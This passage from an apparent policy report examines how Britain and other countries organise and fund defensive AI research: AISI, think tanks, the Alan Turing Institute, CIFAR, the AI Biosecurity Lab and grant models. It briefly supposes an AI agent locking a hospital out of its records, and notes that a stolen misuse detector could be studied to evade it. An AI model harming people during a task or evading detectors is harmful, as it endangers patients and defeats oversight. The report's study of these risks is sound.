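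ai-monitor draws attention to another of the institute's points, which is that companies use their strongest models internally for months before any outside body can examine them, and may never release them. A law that applies only when a product goes on sale would miss that period.

De Zoete and Burnikell warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was already under way. This is a good reason to prepare early, but it also makes the warning hard to disprove. The institute could make later warnings easier to judge by saying in advance what would raise or lower its concern, such as a change in the share of flagged records that people read.

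Burnham responded the next day by asking the institute to publish the letter, quoting it to a committee of MPs and announcing the cabinet committee. He also put AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

The letter is unlikely to have caused all this. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before it was dated. In the previous week a cyberattack, probably assisted by AI, had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A new cabinet committee and a diplomatic plan also take more than a day to prepare. But the letter gave Burnham a statement of the risk that he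 could present to MPs and other governments. He asked the companies to be transparent and to let the institute test their models, but did not announce any requirement to do either.

### What think tanks add

Officials often know they have a problem but have no time to design a solution. A think tank can spend months turning a general worry into a project with a budget, a legal basis and an agency to run it. It can also bring together companies and departments that would be reluctant to speak frankly in a formal consultation, and respond quickly when an event creates demand for ideas. Within a week of AISI's letter, the Institute for Government, a think tank that specialises in how government works, published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* as advice to Burnham's ministers.

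A think tank that publishes enough recommendations will see some of them happen even if it has no influence. The evidence of influence is stronger if the proposal came before the decision and matches it in detail, and if the decision-makers acknowledge the connection. Two American cases meet most of these tests.

In spring 2023 RAND's Jason Matheny proposed to the US Senate that the government require companies to report large AI computing clusters and training runs. He suggested using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. That October President Biden issued an executive order on AI that used the same Act to require reports on both. RAND later confirmed that its staff had helped to draft the order. The unusual legal basis and RAND's confirmation are much stronger evidence of RAND's influence than the timing alone, although other people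 were also advising the White House.

The other proposal came from a university institute that works much like a think tank. In March 2020 John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, called for a national research cloud to give academics computing power and data that, for the most part, only companies could afford. Members of both parties introduced a bill that summer, and by January 2021 Congress had passed a law ordering a task force to plan such a resource. Li served on the task force. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024, and research on safe and secure AI was one of its first priorities. The proposal took almost four years to produce computing time for researchers. Matheny's became policy in about six months through an executive order, which takes less time than building a public service but is easier to undo.

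Think tanks also supply governments with staff. Jade Leung helped lead the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford, and later led OpenAI's governance team. By mid-2026, according to the AI Security Institute, Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Matheny founded CSET and worked in the White House before going to RAND. Such people bring proposals and know which officials can approve them. They may also bring the assumptions of their previous employers, so a government that recruits heavily from a few organisations may hear fewer objections.

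### Dependence on AI companies

An adviser who needs an AI company's money may avoid conclusions that would offend the company, even without explicit pressure. A think tank that gets 40% of its income from one company can foresee how losing that money would affect its staff. OpenAI is among the companies that fund think tanks. Indirect ties can also raise doubts. RAND's part in Biden's order drew criticism because the think tank had taken more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main donor had also invested in Anthropic.

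A think tank should publish the size and purpose of every large grant and limit how much of its income comes from any one company. If it keeps enough in reserve to replace its largest donor's funding for a year, it can afford to lose that donor. Companies should have no say over drafts beyond correcting facts and protecting real secrets.

Even taxpayer-funded bodies can depend on companies for access to models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two companies were planning not to give AISI access to new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by the time it wrote to Burnham, so the gap in access to OpenAI's models did not last. But an institute that relies on permission has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses. A legal right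 of access would remove that reason and let the institute examine models that companies use only internally.

The prospect of a future job can also influence advisers. In a letter the UK Parliament published in September, the chair of a House of Commons committee raised concerns about Matt Clifford, whom Anthropic had appointed to a global lobbying role. Clifford chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, and was once the prime minister's AI adviser.

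The usual safeguard is to vet such appointments. When Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created AISI, became an adviser to Anthropic, officials checked his earlier dealings with the company. Their *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* mentions one roundtable in May 2023 and possible encounters at larger events, and says they found no suggestion that he had acted in office with the job in mind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI's origin to what appears to be the same roundtable, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak how fast AI was advancing. Vetting can detect a favour to a future employer, but it is less useful for noticing when ministers have heard about a risk mainly from the companies that create it. That is a reason to have independent scientists in the same meetings.

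### Overlapping mandates

By the end of November 2026, several parts of the British government shared responsibility for AI risk, including AISI, the NCSC, the AI minister, the Security Minister and the new cabinet committee. The government had also committed £115 million to two new programmes, one for AI biosecurity and one for responding to incidents involving AI agents. Some overlap is useful because a second team may notice what the first has missed, but it becomes dangerous in an emergency if each body expects another to act.

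Suppose a company's AI agent locks a hospital out of its records. The NCSC might treat this as a cyberattack, AISI as evidence about how agents behave, and the new response team as its own case. These bodies could publish an agreement naming one lead for each type of incident and setting out when the lead passes to someone else. They should then rehearse it, since people often discover gaps in such agreements only when they try to use them.

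The roles of tester and investigator also need to be separate. One of the summer's incidents happened in tests run by AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access. The institute stopped the work, investigated itself and published the results, and it has used the NCSC's advice to make its tests more secure. This was responsible, but an outside investigation would have been more convincing, as it would be for any organisation that causes an accident.

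An advisory body can also serve ministers well while neglecting Parliament. In a September 2026 letter, also published by the UK Parliament, a committee investigating AI's effects on business and work complained that AISI had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting the committee had requested. The institute then proposed a date when MPs would be away. Terms of reference that set a deadline for answering Parliament would give such requests the same standing as those from ministers.

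### Sudden abolition

When a prime minister or president creates something by announcement, a successor can abolish it the same way. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued, which removed the basis for the reporting duty that RAND had proposed. The national research resource, however, originated in an act of Congress, and its pilot continued under Trump. In October 2025 the British government closed the committee that had vetted Sunak's job at Anthropic and divided its work between two other bodies.

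Setting up a body by law makes it harder to abolish quietly, since legislators have to debate the change. But a statute takes time to pass and may fix a remit that soon becomes outdated, a serious problem in a field where AISI's assessment of the risk changed so much in one year. A reasonable compromise is to start with a taskforce that has an end date, then give permanent functions, such as testing models or investigating incidents, a legal basis if a review finds that they work.

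Advisers can also limit the damage themselves. A council that publishes its evidence and methods as it works gives its successor material that might otherwise be lost. Appointing members for overlapping terms keeps some experience in the group through a change of government. Research grants should come from a separate organisation with its own multi-year budget, so that closing an advisory council does not also stop the experiments it recommended.

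## Where to house the research: universities, government institutes and independent laboratories

Advisory bodies can recommend experiments, but another institution has to employ the researchers who run them. That institution affects which models and confidential information the researchers can see, how fast they can recruit colleagues, and what they may publish. The table compares five kinds of host institution on six criteria. It describes typical cases, several of which a well-written agreement can improve.

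| | Single university centre | Shared national institute | Hub and spoke | Government institute | Independent laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier models** | Mostly public and open-weight models | By agreement with companies | The hub can negotiate for everyone | Often before release, if companies agree | By agreement with companies |
| **Classified information** | Rarely | Through officials who work there | At the hub, if anywhere | Yes, for cleared staff | Through government partners |
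| **Pay and hiring** | University pay and procedures | Somewhat more flexible | University pay at the spokes | Special allowances, but security checks take time | Sets its own |
| **Computing power** | Applies for time on national machines | Applies, or buys its own | The hub can buy for everyone | Priority on national machines | Buys it or relies on gifts |
| **Independence** | Strong towards ministers, weaker towards the university | Weak if one funder dominates | Strong at the spokes, weaker at the hub | Weak towards ministers | Depends on who pays |
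| **Survival** | Depends on a department and a few donors | Usually outlasts a minister, though its mission may not | Can lose a spoke, but not the hub's budget | Depends on the government of the day | Depends on renewed grants |

Some of these weaknesses are easier to fix than others. A government can lend a university computing time, and a donor can top up salaries. It is much harder to share secret intelligence with an outside laboratory, or to make an institute independent of the ministry that pays its staff. Funders should give most weight to the weaknesses they could not fix later.

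### A single university centre

A university offers academic freedom, students, and colleagues in other fields, but it can also close a centre against the wishes of its staff. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and it studied risks from AI and engineered pathogens long before most governments did. In 2018 it won a grant of more than £10 million from Open Philanthropy. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, although many of its researchers came from other fields.

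According to FHI, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford said little except that the closure followed its usual consideration of how to organise research, so most of what is known about the dispute comes from FHI. FHI's reputation had also suffered in January 2023, when Bostrom apologised for a racist email from the 1990s. But the freeze began more than two years before the apology, so the email cannot explain how the decline started.

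A hiring freeze can end a centre without anyone deciding to close it. If a centre has 40 staff, loses a quarter of them each year and cannot replace them, it will have about 17 after three years. Those who stay also have more reason to look for other jobs. The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside the Future of Humanity Institute, became an independent non-profit in 2021, before the institute closed, and is still working.

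A funder can reduce this danger in the grant agreement. The centre should be free to fill every post the grant pays for, and it should report to someone above department level. If the university closes the centre, the agreement should let the remaining money, the data and any willing staff move to another host. Universities may resist these terms because they remain liable as employers. A funder that cannot get these terms should consider a different host before committing ten years of funding.

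Singapore has given a single university centre a national role. Nanyang Technological University opened its Digital Trust Centre in 2022 with S$50 million from two government agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the National Research Foundation. In 2024 the government named the centre the country's AI safety institute. The government still makes policy, while the centre does its own research and supports work at other institutions, within aims agreed with the agencies. The agencies control the centre mainly by deciding whether to renew its funding.

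Housing an institute at a university suits work that can be done in the open. In 2025, for example, Singapore's institute led an exercise in which institutes from several countries tested how well AI safeguards held up in ten languages. The exercise required native speakers and a shared method, but no security clearances. A university would be less suitable for tests that rely on secret knowledge of weapons.

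### A shared national institute

Several universities can instead share one institute. Five universities and a public research council founded the Alan Turing Institute in 2015. It began as Britain's national institute for data science and added AI two years later, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. Its three main subjects were the environment, health and national security. The Turing is an independent charity, but it depends heavily on public money, including £100 million the government promised it in 2024.

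In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Alan Turing Institute demanding that the institute put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first. *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) reports that the letter acknowledged the institute's independence but stressed its "current reliance on public funding". Kyle wanted new leaders with a background in the field and said the government might review the institute's long-term funding the following year. In return, the government would maintain its defence and security research funding for three years, place more of its own staff in the institute, and supply new research problems.

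The institute agreed within six weeks. *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that it kept the right to continue work on health and the environment where this served the aims of the government or its private funders. In September its chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned and Kyle moved to another job, but the new direction did not change. *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reported that month that the institute looked set to press ahead. In October a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would protect the Turing's other AI research, and the minister's answer in November described the same shift (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

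The Turing closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* attributes this to Kyle's letter. But the institute's chief scientist had said in April, three months before that letter, that only 22 of 104 projects would go forward. Ninety-three staff had also signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership at the end of 2024. So the institute was going to shrink anyway, and Kyle's letter mostly influenced which work remained.

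The result is mixed for defensive research. The Turing started a new mission to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks, which is work that benefits many organisations. But a health project can also be defensive, such as one that helps hospitals notice an outbreak, and a minister who asks for "defence" may be thinking of the armed forces. Funders who want protective research should therefore name the harm they want to prevent.

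The institute's future remained uncertain after the overhaul. UKRI, the national research funding body, reviewed it in 2026. According to *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the review panel found scientific excellence but judged that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and told the institute to reinstate outside scientific advice and scrutiny. The institute also had to agree with the research council that funds it on how to measure value for money, and to produce a plan by September for independent assessment.

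The institute's new chief executive, George Williamson, presented its research agenda on 17 November. It has five goals for national resilience, and Williamson argued that Britain had designed its critical systems for efficiency and now had to make them better at withstanding shocks, according to Retail Times' *UK needs new AI capabilities* (2026). This agenda is closer to defensive research in the broad sense than Kyle's letter was. On 30 November Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress". That is better than the earlier verdict, but the institute has not yet achieved value for money.

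The Turing also houses the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which studies policy on AI and national security. Computer Weekly lists CETaS among the existing security work that the institute plans to build on, so the change of direction helped CETaS while many other teams lost their place at the institute. A small policy centre inside a large institute has contacts and administrative support that it could not get alone, but its future also depends on whether the institute still wants to work on its subject.

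Legal independence gave the Turing little protection because it depended so heavily on one funder. UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports that an earlier five-year review had stressed the importance of sustained core funding. But steady funding had not given the institute a clear purpose, and ministers were entitled to ask what the public was getting. One compromise would let agencies choose the research problems for most of the budget and reserve a fixed share, perhaps a fifth, for the institute's own scientists, so that they could investigate threats the agencies had missed. Outside reviewers could judge both parts.

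### Hub and spoke

In a hub-and-spoke model, a small central office sets the direction while partner institutions do the research. Canada's programme works much like this. The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It gave C$27 million of this to a research programme at CIFAR, a charity that funds networks of researchers who stay at their own universities. The government directs a separate stream of work through the National Research Council, its own research organisation.

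At CIFAR, researchers propose projects and the programme's academic leaders choose among them with expert advice. This keeps ministers out of individual scientific decisions, while the separate stream lets them commission the research they need. CIFAR answers to the government for the whole sum and research teams answer to CIFAR for their grants, so either funder can withdraw its money. But a minister who wants to know why a project failed has to ask through two organisations.

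India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 and describes its structure as "hub and spoke". The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics and IT ministry, and the spokes are universities, research institutes and companies. The mission invites proposals on chosen topics, and a technical committee helps select which proposals to accept. Early projects included work on removing unwanted knowledge from models, reducing bias and detecting deepfakes.

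The mission has budgeted ₹20.46 crore (about $2.4 million) for safe and trusted AI, which is 0.2% of its total of roughly ₹10,372 crore. It set aside more than 220 times as much for computing power, which the spokes can also use. India is therefore more likely to lack the money to pay researchers for long enough to do difficult work than to lack computing power.

| Arrangement | Public money | Who chooses the projects | How the funder holds partners to account |
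|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | £100m over five years from 2024, besides other public grants | Its leaders, with some problems supplied by government | UKRI reviews, an agreed value-for-money measure and the threat to review funding |
| Canada, through CIFAR | C$27m of a C$50m programme over five years | Academic leaders, from researchers' proposals | A funding agreement with CIFAR, which makes grants to the teams |
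| Singapore, at Nanyang | S$50m at the centre's launch in 2022 | The centre, within aims agreed with government agencies | The decision whether to renew |
| India | ₹20.46 crore for safe and trusted AI | The ministry's mission, with a technical committee | Separate agreements for each project |

A hub-and-spoke network can start quickly because the laboratories already exist. It also draws on people a central institute would struggle to hire, such as a specialist in one regional language or a doctor who knows how a rural hospital keeps its records. If one partner fails, the others can continue.

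The drawback is that every researcher has another employer. Universities promote staff for publications, so researchers at a spoke may finish a paper and abandon its software. Each team may also get little money. CIFAR's C$27 million comes to C$5.4 million a year, which would give each of 20 teams C$270,000 a year if shared equally, enough for perhaps two experienced researchers or a few students. A one-year grant is also too short for a doctorate, which takes about four years.

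The hub can correct some of this by paying in stages and withholding the last payment until somebody else can run the software. It can also set aside part of its budget, say 10%, to pay one spoke to test what another has built. A deepfake detector that works only on its inventors' own examples would fail this test before a police force relied on it.

### A government institute

The UK's AI Safety Institute does both research and testing within government. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three functions: to test advanced AI systems, to do basic research on safety, and to help companies, governments, academics and the public exchange information. It is not a regulator and does not declare models safe. Companies remain responsible for deciding whether to release their models. This makes it easier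 for them to cooperate, because a bad result does not automatically block a product.

The paper gives two reasons for having such an institute within government. Tests related to national security require very sensitive knowledge, which only governments hold. Rival companies also find it difficult to share information, partly because of competition law, so they need an intermediary they all trust. The argument about secrecy is convincing for a test of whether a model could help make a chemical weapon, because even writing the questions may require secret information. It is less convincing for most alignment research, which universities and companies do without security clearance. The paper partly accepts this, and says the institute should concentrate on research that others cannot or will not do.

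The AI Security Institute (AISI) has far more resources than the university programmes. It reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than ten times the yearly average of Canada's C$50 million programme. It has over 100 technical staff and priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Some of those machines are in universities, which have to apply to use them. Its advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio and people from national security agencies.

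AISI also pays better than many public institutions. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year by adding a special allowance to ordinary civil service pay. The Alan Turing Institute's October 2026 job advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, offered £96,000 to £115,000. Leading AI companies can pay several times either amount. AISI's stronger attraction is that its staff may examine models before release, although companies can refuse to provide them.

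The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and took its current name in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026, Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute. According to *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026), AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, together with responsibility for AI strategy and AI adoption in public services.

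The move shortened the route to the prime minister, as the directors' letter in November showed. It also separated AISI from some of the people who would use its findings. Cyber security policy went to the culture department, while AI investment and infrastructure went to the business department (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). The AI minister now works across two departments. A finding about how AI agents attack company networks may therefore have to pass through three parts of government before it leads to a rule change.

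Reorganising also took time. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reported that one consultant who works closely with the government expected to get nothing done before September or October. Koopman found that nearly two months after the announcement, ministers had still not allocated a few policy areas and some staff did not know where they would work. There is no sign that AISI stopped working. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, still counted more than a hundred technical experts there in October, and gave the institute a significant role in developing technical standards.

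Dependence on a few people is a more serious weakness. At the end of September, Jade Leung stepped back for personal reasons from two full-time jobs, at AISI and as the prime minister's adviser, leaving the government with two important posts to fill at once. Leung stayed on as AISI's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This kept some of that experience within government. An institute can prepare for such a loss by giving each senior post a deputy who attends the same meetings.

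AISI has worked under three prime ministers from two parties and outlived the department that housed it, but its legal position is weaker than this record suggests. Moving it took only an announcement, and a future prime minister could close it almost as easily. Outside researchers would be safer if they kept copies of AISI's public testing tools and could maintain them without its help. AISI already makes this possible for Inspect, its software for testing models, by publishing the code.

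### An independent laboratory

An independent laboratory can hire and buy equipment under its own rules while working closely with government. Britain is about to try this for biology. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (24 October 2026) describes a non-profit organisation supported by public money and by credits from AI companies. The lab is meant to be autonomous enough to move as fast as a company working on AI and biology, and to attract staff from industry as well as universities.

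The lab's first two tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. Early detection clearly favors defenders, since it is of little use to someone making a pathogen. Faster drug design needs more care. If it involves general tools for designing proteins, the lab should publish the treatments and keep the tools private.

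Much depends on the lab's partners:

- The **UK Health Security Agency** deals with outbreaks of human disease and would be a main user of any warning system.
- The **Animal and Plant Health Agency** can contribute knowledge of animal diseases, some of which spread to people.
- The **Defence Science and Technology Laboratory** has experience with dangerous agents and classified work that a new non-profit organisation would take years to build up.
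- The **Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency** will work with the lab to prepare for health emergencies and to inform the regulation of medicines designed with AI.

These ties address two common weaknesses of independent laboratories, poor access to sensitive information and a lack of users. They could also delay warnings. If the lab detects a suspicious outbreak in farm animals, both the human and the animal health agencies might reasonably expect to lead, and the defence laboratory might want to restrict the data. The partners should agree in advance who can release a warning, and how quickly.

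OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab access to relevant models, and Google DeepMind has said it will look to do the same. This gives the lab better tools than most university groups have. The lab would have a conflict of interest if it also had to judge whether those companies' models were too dangerous to release. Its first tasks do not include that judgement. AISI is better placed to make it, and the two roles should stay separate.

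Even without a conflict, a lab that builds its outbreak detector around one company's model is vulnerable if the company withdraws the model or changes its price. It can limit this risk by checking that its most important tools also work with a second supplier's model or an open-weight one. METR, the independent evaluator, depends on companies more narrowly. It has accepted free access and computing credits from them but takes no payment from them for its evaluations.

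A scientific advisory committee will draw its members from universities, industry and the third sector, meaning charities and similar bodies. The government has not yet said who will appoint them or what powers they will have. To be useful, the committee needs to see projects before they begin and publish its advice unless security reasons prevent it. Members who work for a company should leave the room when the lab decides whether to buy or rely on that company's products. The committee would also benefit from a member who has run a public health laboratory, because scientists may not know how long an overworked team would take to adopt a new test.

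### Keeping university research secure

Universities share results, welcome visitors and work with partners abroad, which helps science but also makes theft easier. CETaS and Cardiff University examined this problem in an April 2025 report on AI research. Its findings matter particularly for defensive research because someone who steals a tool for detecting AI misuse can study it to find ways around it, as ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* explains.

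The report found that academics' awareness of the risks was uneven. Many also had little reason to follow the official guidance, because their careers depend on publishing. Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025) adds that researchers struggle to predict how others might misuse their work. They also have to do time-consuming checks on foreign partners without clear information about current threats.

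Other evidence confirms that universities are exposed to attack. Britain's domestic intelligence service briefed university leaders in April 2024 on attempts by hostile states to take intellectual property. ITPro also cites Microsoft's finding that almost half of British higher education institutions experienced attacks or breaches every week. Most of those involved ordinary methods such as phishing, which criminals seeking money also use. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how often spies steal AI research, though it is a good reason to improve basic security.

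The report made 13 recommendations, including these:

- Universities should have to train new staff and postgraduate researchers in research security before they can receive grants, using a course accredited by the National Protective Security Authority.
- Institutions should assess the risks of AI research before publishing it.
- A trusted body, such as UKRI, should oversee a central record of risks and of decisions about them, so that universities need not repeat the same checks.
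- The government should regularly advise on which foreign institutions are high-risk, and give more money to the team that helps academics check potential partners.

Training is the cheapest of these, and universities cannot ignore it when it is linked to grants. But a certificate shows only that someone took the course. A funder could also test whether behaviour changes, for instance by sending harmless phishing messages before and after the training, or checking whether researchers ask for advice more often.

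The assessments before publication would cost more, and how much more depends on their design. A university that publishes 500 papers on AI a year would need 5,000 hours to give each one a ten-hour review, roughly the working time of three people. If it instead spent 15 minutes on each paper and fully reviewed only the riskiest 5%, it would need 125 hours for the quick checks and 250 for the 25 full reviews, or 375 in all. The quick check will miss some dangerous papers, so it should concentrate on clear signs, such as instructions for avoiding a detector or details of a flaw that nobody has fixed.

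A doctoral student who learns after three years that the main result must stay secret may have no thesis. It is fairer to assess the project before the student starts, agree which parts may be published, and review it again only if something changes. Reviewers should also have a deadline of, say, ten working days, and the paper should be published if they give no reason to delay by then.

A central record would save work, but a detailed list of sensitive projects and their weaknesses would be valuable to a spy. The record could hold only the foreign partner's name, the decision and a contact, while each university keeps the details.

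Lists of high-risk institutions can also drive away foreign researchers. Between 2018 and 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that included many cases against academics. The department ended it after critics argued that it had cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese origin. British universities rely on foreign students and staff in AI, and could lose more knowledge by driving them away than through theft. Controls should therefore depend on the project and on the institution that wants access, and anyone who loses a post or a partnership should be able to appeal.

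The report addressed several recommendations to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which no longer exists. Someone in the departments that inherited its work needs to take on these recommendations, or no one will be responsible for providing the advice universities are waiting for.

Most defensive research should stay open, whatever controls universities adopt. The main exceptions are unpatched flaws, sensitive data and tools that give attackers something they do not already have.

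### Matching the work to the host

A funder should first rule out any host that lacks something essential to the project, such as access to unreleased models or secret data. It should then pick the remaining host whose main weakness would harm the project least.

| Kind of research | Best host | What to put in the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of unreleased models, or tests that need secret knowledge of weapons | Government institute | A protected right to publish findings that are safe to share |
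| Basic research on alignment and on how models work | Single university centre | Freedom to hire within the grant, and to move if the university closes the centre |
| Failures that differ between languages, hospitals or regions | Hub and spoke | Money for partners to test one another's results |
| A long programme that many universities and agencies need, such as protecting power and transport networks | Shared national institute | Several years of core funding and regular outside scientific review |
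| Tools that users need someone to maintain, such as an outbreak detector | Independent laboratory | Named users, and a second supplier for essential models |
| Investigations of mistakes by a government or an AI company | University or laboratory that takes no money from the organisation under investigation | Access to the relevant records |

Under this rule, projects that sound alike may belong in different places. A test of whether an unreleased model can help someone grow a dangerous virus belongs in a government institute. A study of why models ignore instructions can use open-weight models, so a university can do it even though those models are some months behind the frontier. If the study later needs an unreleased model, one researcher can go to AISI for six months while the rest of the team stays at the university.

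Larger projects may need several hosts. For example, a university could use public genetic data to develop a method for tracing an engineered pathogen to its source. An independent laboratory could turn the method into reliable software, and a defence laboratory could test it on samples that nobody else may handle. The work should move once there is something complete to pass on, such as a dataset or a working program, and at least one person should move with it. Each transfer takes months of contracts and explanations, so a project with two or three people should usually stay with one host, even if it is only the second-best choice.

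## How to fund defensive research

The terms of a project's funding affect who applies, how soon the work can start and what happens if it goes badly. A funder who can describe the solution in advance can offer a prize for it. If the funder knows only which problem matters, it may be better to fund many small attempts, or to back one team and let it choose its methods.

### Open grants

In an open grant programme, the funder announces a topic, researchers send in proposals and reviewers choose among them. This suits questions with many plausible approaches, because the funder doesn't need to know beforehand who has the best one. AISI runs several such programmes. Its Systemic Safety Grants began in 2024 with about £4 million, in awards of up to £200,000, and its Challenge Fund followed in 2025 with £5 million and the same limit per award. The Alignment Project, which started in 2025, offers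 up to £1 million per project. By February 2026 it had £27 million from governments, companies and charities, and had made its first awards to 60 projects in eight countries. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a white paper written with the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes the project as the first pooled international fund of its kind.

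Open grants are slow. A representative of an American charity told the white paper's team that five months from call to payment was probably the best case, with delays at the board and in sending money abroad. AISI estimated in early 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. A cyber test that is hard enough when a team applies for a grant may be too easy by the time the money arrives.

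Applying also takes researchers' time. If 500 teams compete for 25 grants of £200,000, and each spends £8,000 worth of staff time on its proposal, together they spend £4 million competing for £5 million. The funder could first ask for two pages, at a cost of perhaps £800 per team, and then invite 75 teams to write a full proposal. The total cost of applying would fall to £1 million.

Reviewers are not very consistent either. The Paris Peace Forum cites a study of medical research proposals in which two reviewers of the same proposal agreed little more often than by chance. Other research it cites found that proposals spanning several disciplines succeed less often, which is a problem for defensive research because it needs both machine learning and security expertise. Some funders have tried remedies. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, for example, has drawn lots among proposals that passed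 a quality threshold. A lottery can't identify the best proposal, but it avoids long arguments over differences that reviewers can't reliably detect. In defensive research, the draw should come after proposals are screened for misuse.

### One large grant

Small grants rarely pay for a team of specialists to work together for years with a lot of computing power. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist. This is the charity's largest AI safety grant so far, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

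Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution has a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to other researchers (*Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). The remaining $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

Holding back about a third of the money limits the loss if Resolution cannot recruit, but it offers less protection if Resolution recruits well and the research leads nowhere. Tying the money to results would be difficult because there is no agreed test for whether a theory of alignment is correct, and a team that is paid only for a breakthrough may exaggerate its findings. Resolution also hopes to learn why alignment is hard, so proof that a popular approach fails could be a useful result. Halfway through, a funder could ask outside researchers what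 the team has learned, including what it has ruled out, and use their answers to decide on the next payment.

A large grant can also move researchers between organizations without adding many to the field. Resolution pays well above what universities and non-profits usually do, although it won't match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. If it hires 60 people and 30 of them leave similar work at universities or AISI, the field gains far fewer than 60 researchers. Hiring from companies' capabilities teams would add more people to the field.

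Coefficient Giving is currently Resolution's only funder, so Resolution could lose all its funding if the charity changes its mind or loses its money. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its research fund had committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months, and the Paris Peace Forum reports that grantees lost their support overnight. Resolution plans to seek other funders once it has results. Until then, its best protection is to receive money well before it needs it.

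Large grants appeal to funders partly because they save staff time. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and investigating one grant of $160 million takes far fewer people than investigating 160 grants of $1 million. It has also simplified approval, so that a typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Such speed is valuable in this field, but having fewer approvers means fewer people who might notice a mistake. Making a small first payment, then reviewing the grant more fully before the next, would keep most of the speed.

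### A director who can stop projects

Another option is to appoint a programme director who sets a goal, funds several teams and moves money between them as the evidence changes. This suits work whose parts must fit together, especially when the technology is changing quickly. DARPA made the method famous, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also uses it.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. When it began in 2024, its director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as power grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. The plan included developing specialised machine learning. ARIA paid up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) then invited anyone to apply by 1 October for a single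 grant of £18 million.

Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple mentioned to colleagues that the programme would probably not select any of the teams, because general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the abilities the grant was supposed to produce. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed on a call. ARIA had the authority to abandon the selection that late, but Dalrymple admits in the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) that this had not occurred to him before his colleague suggested it.

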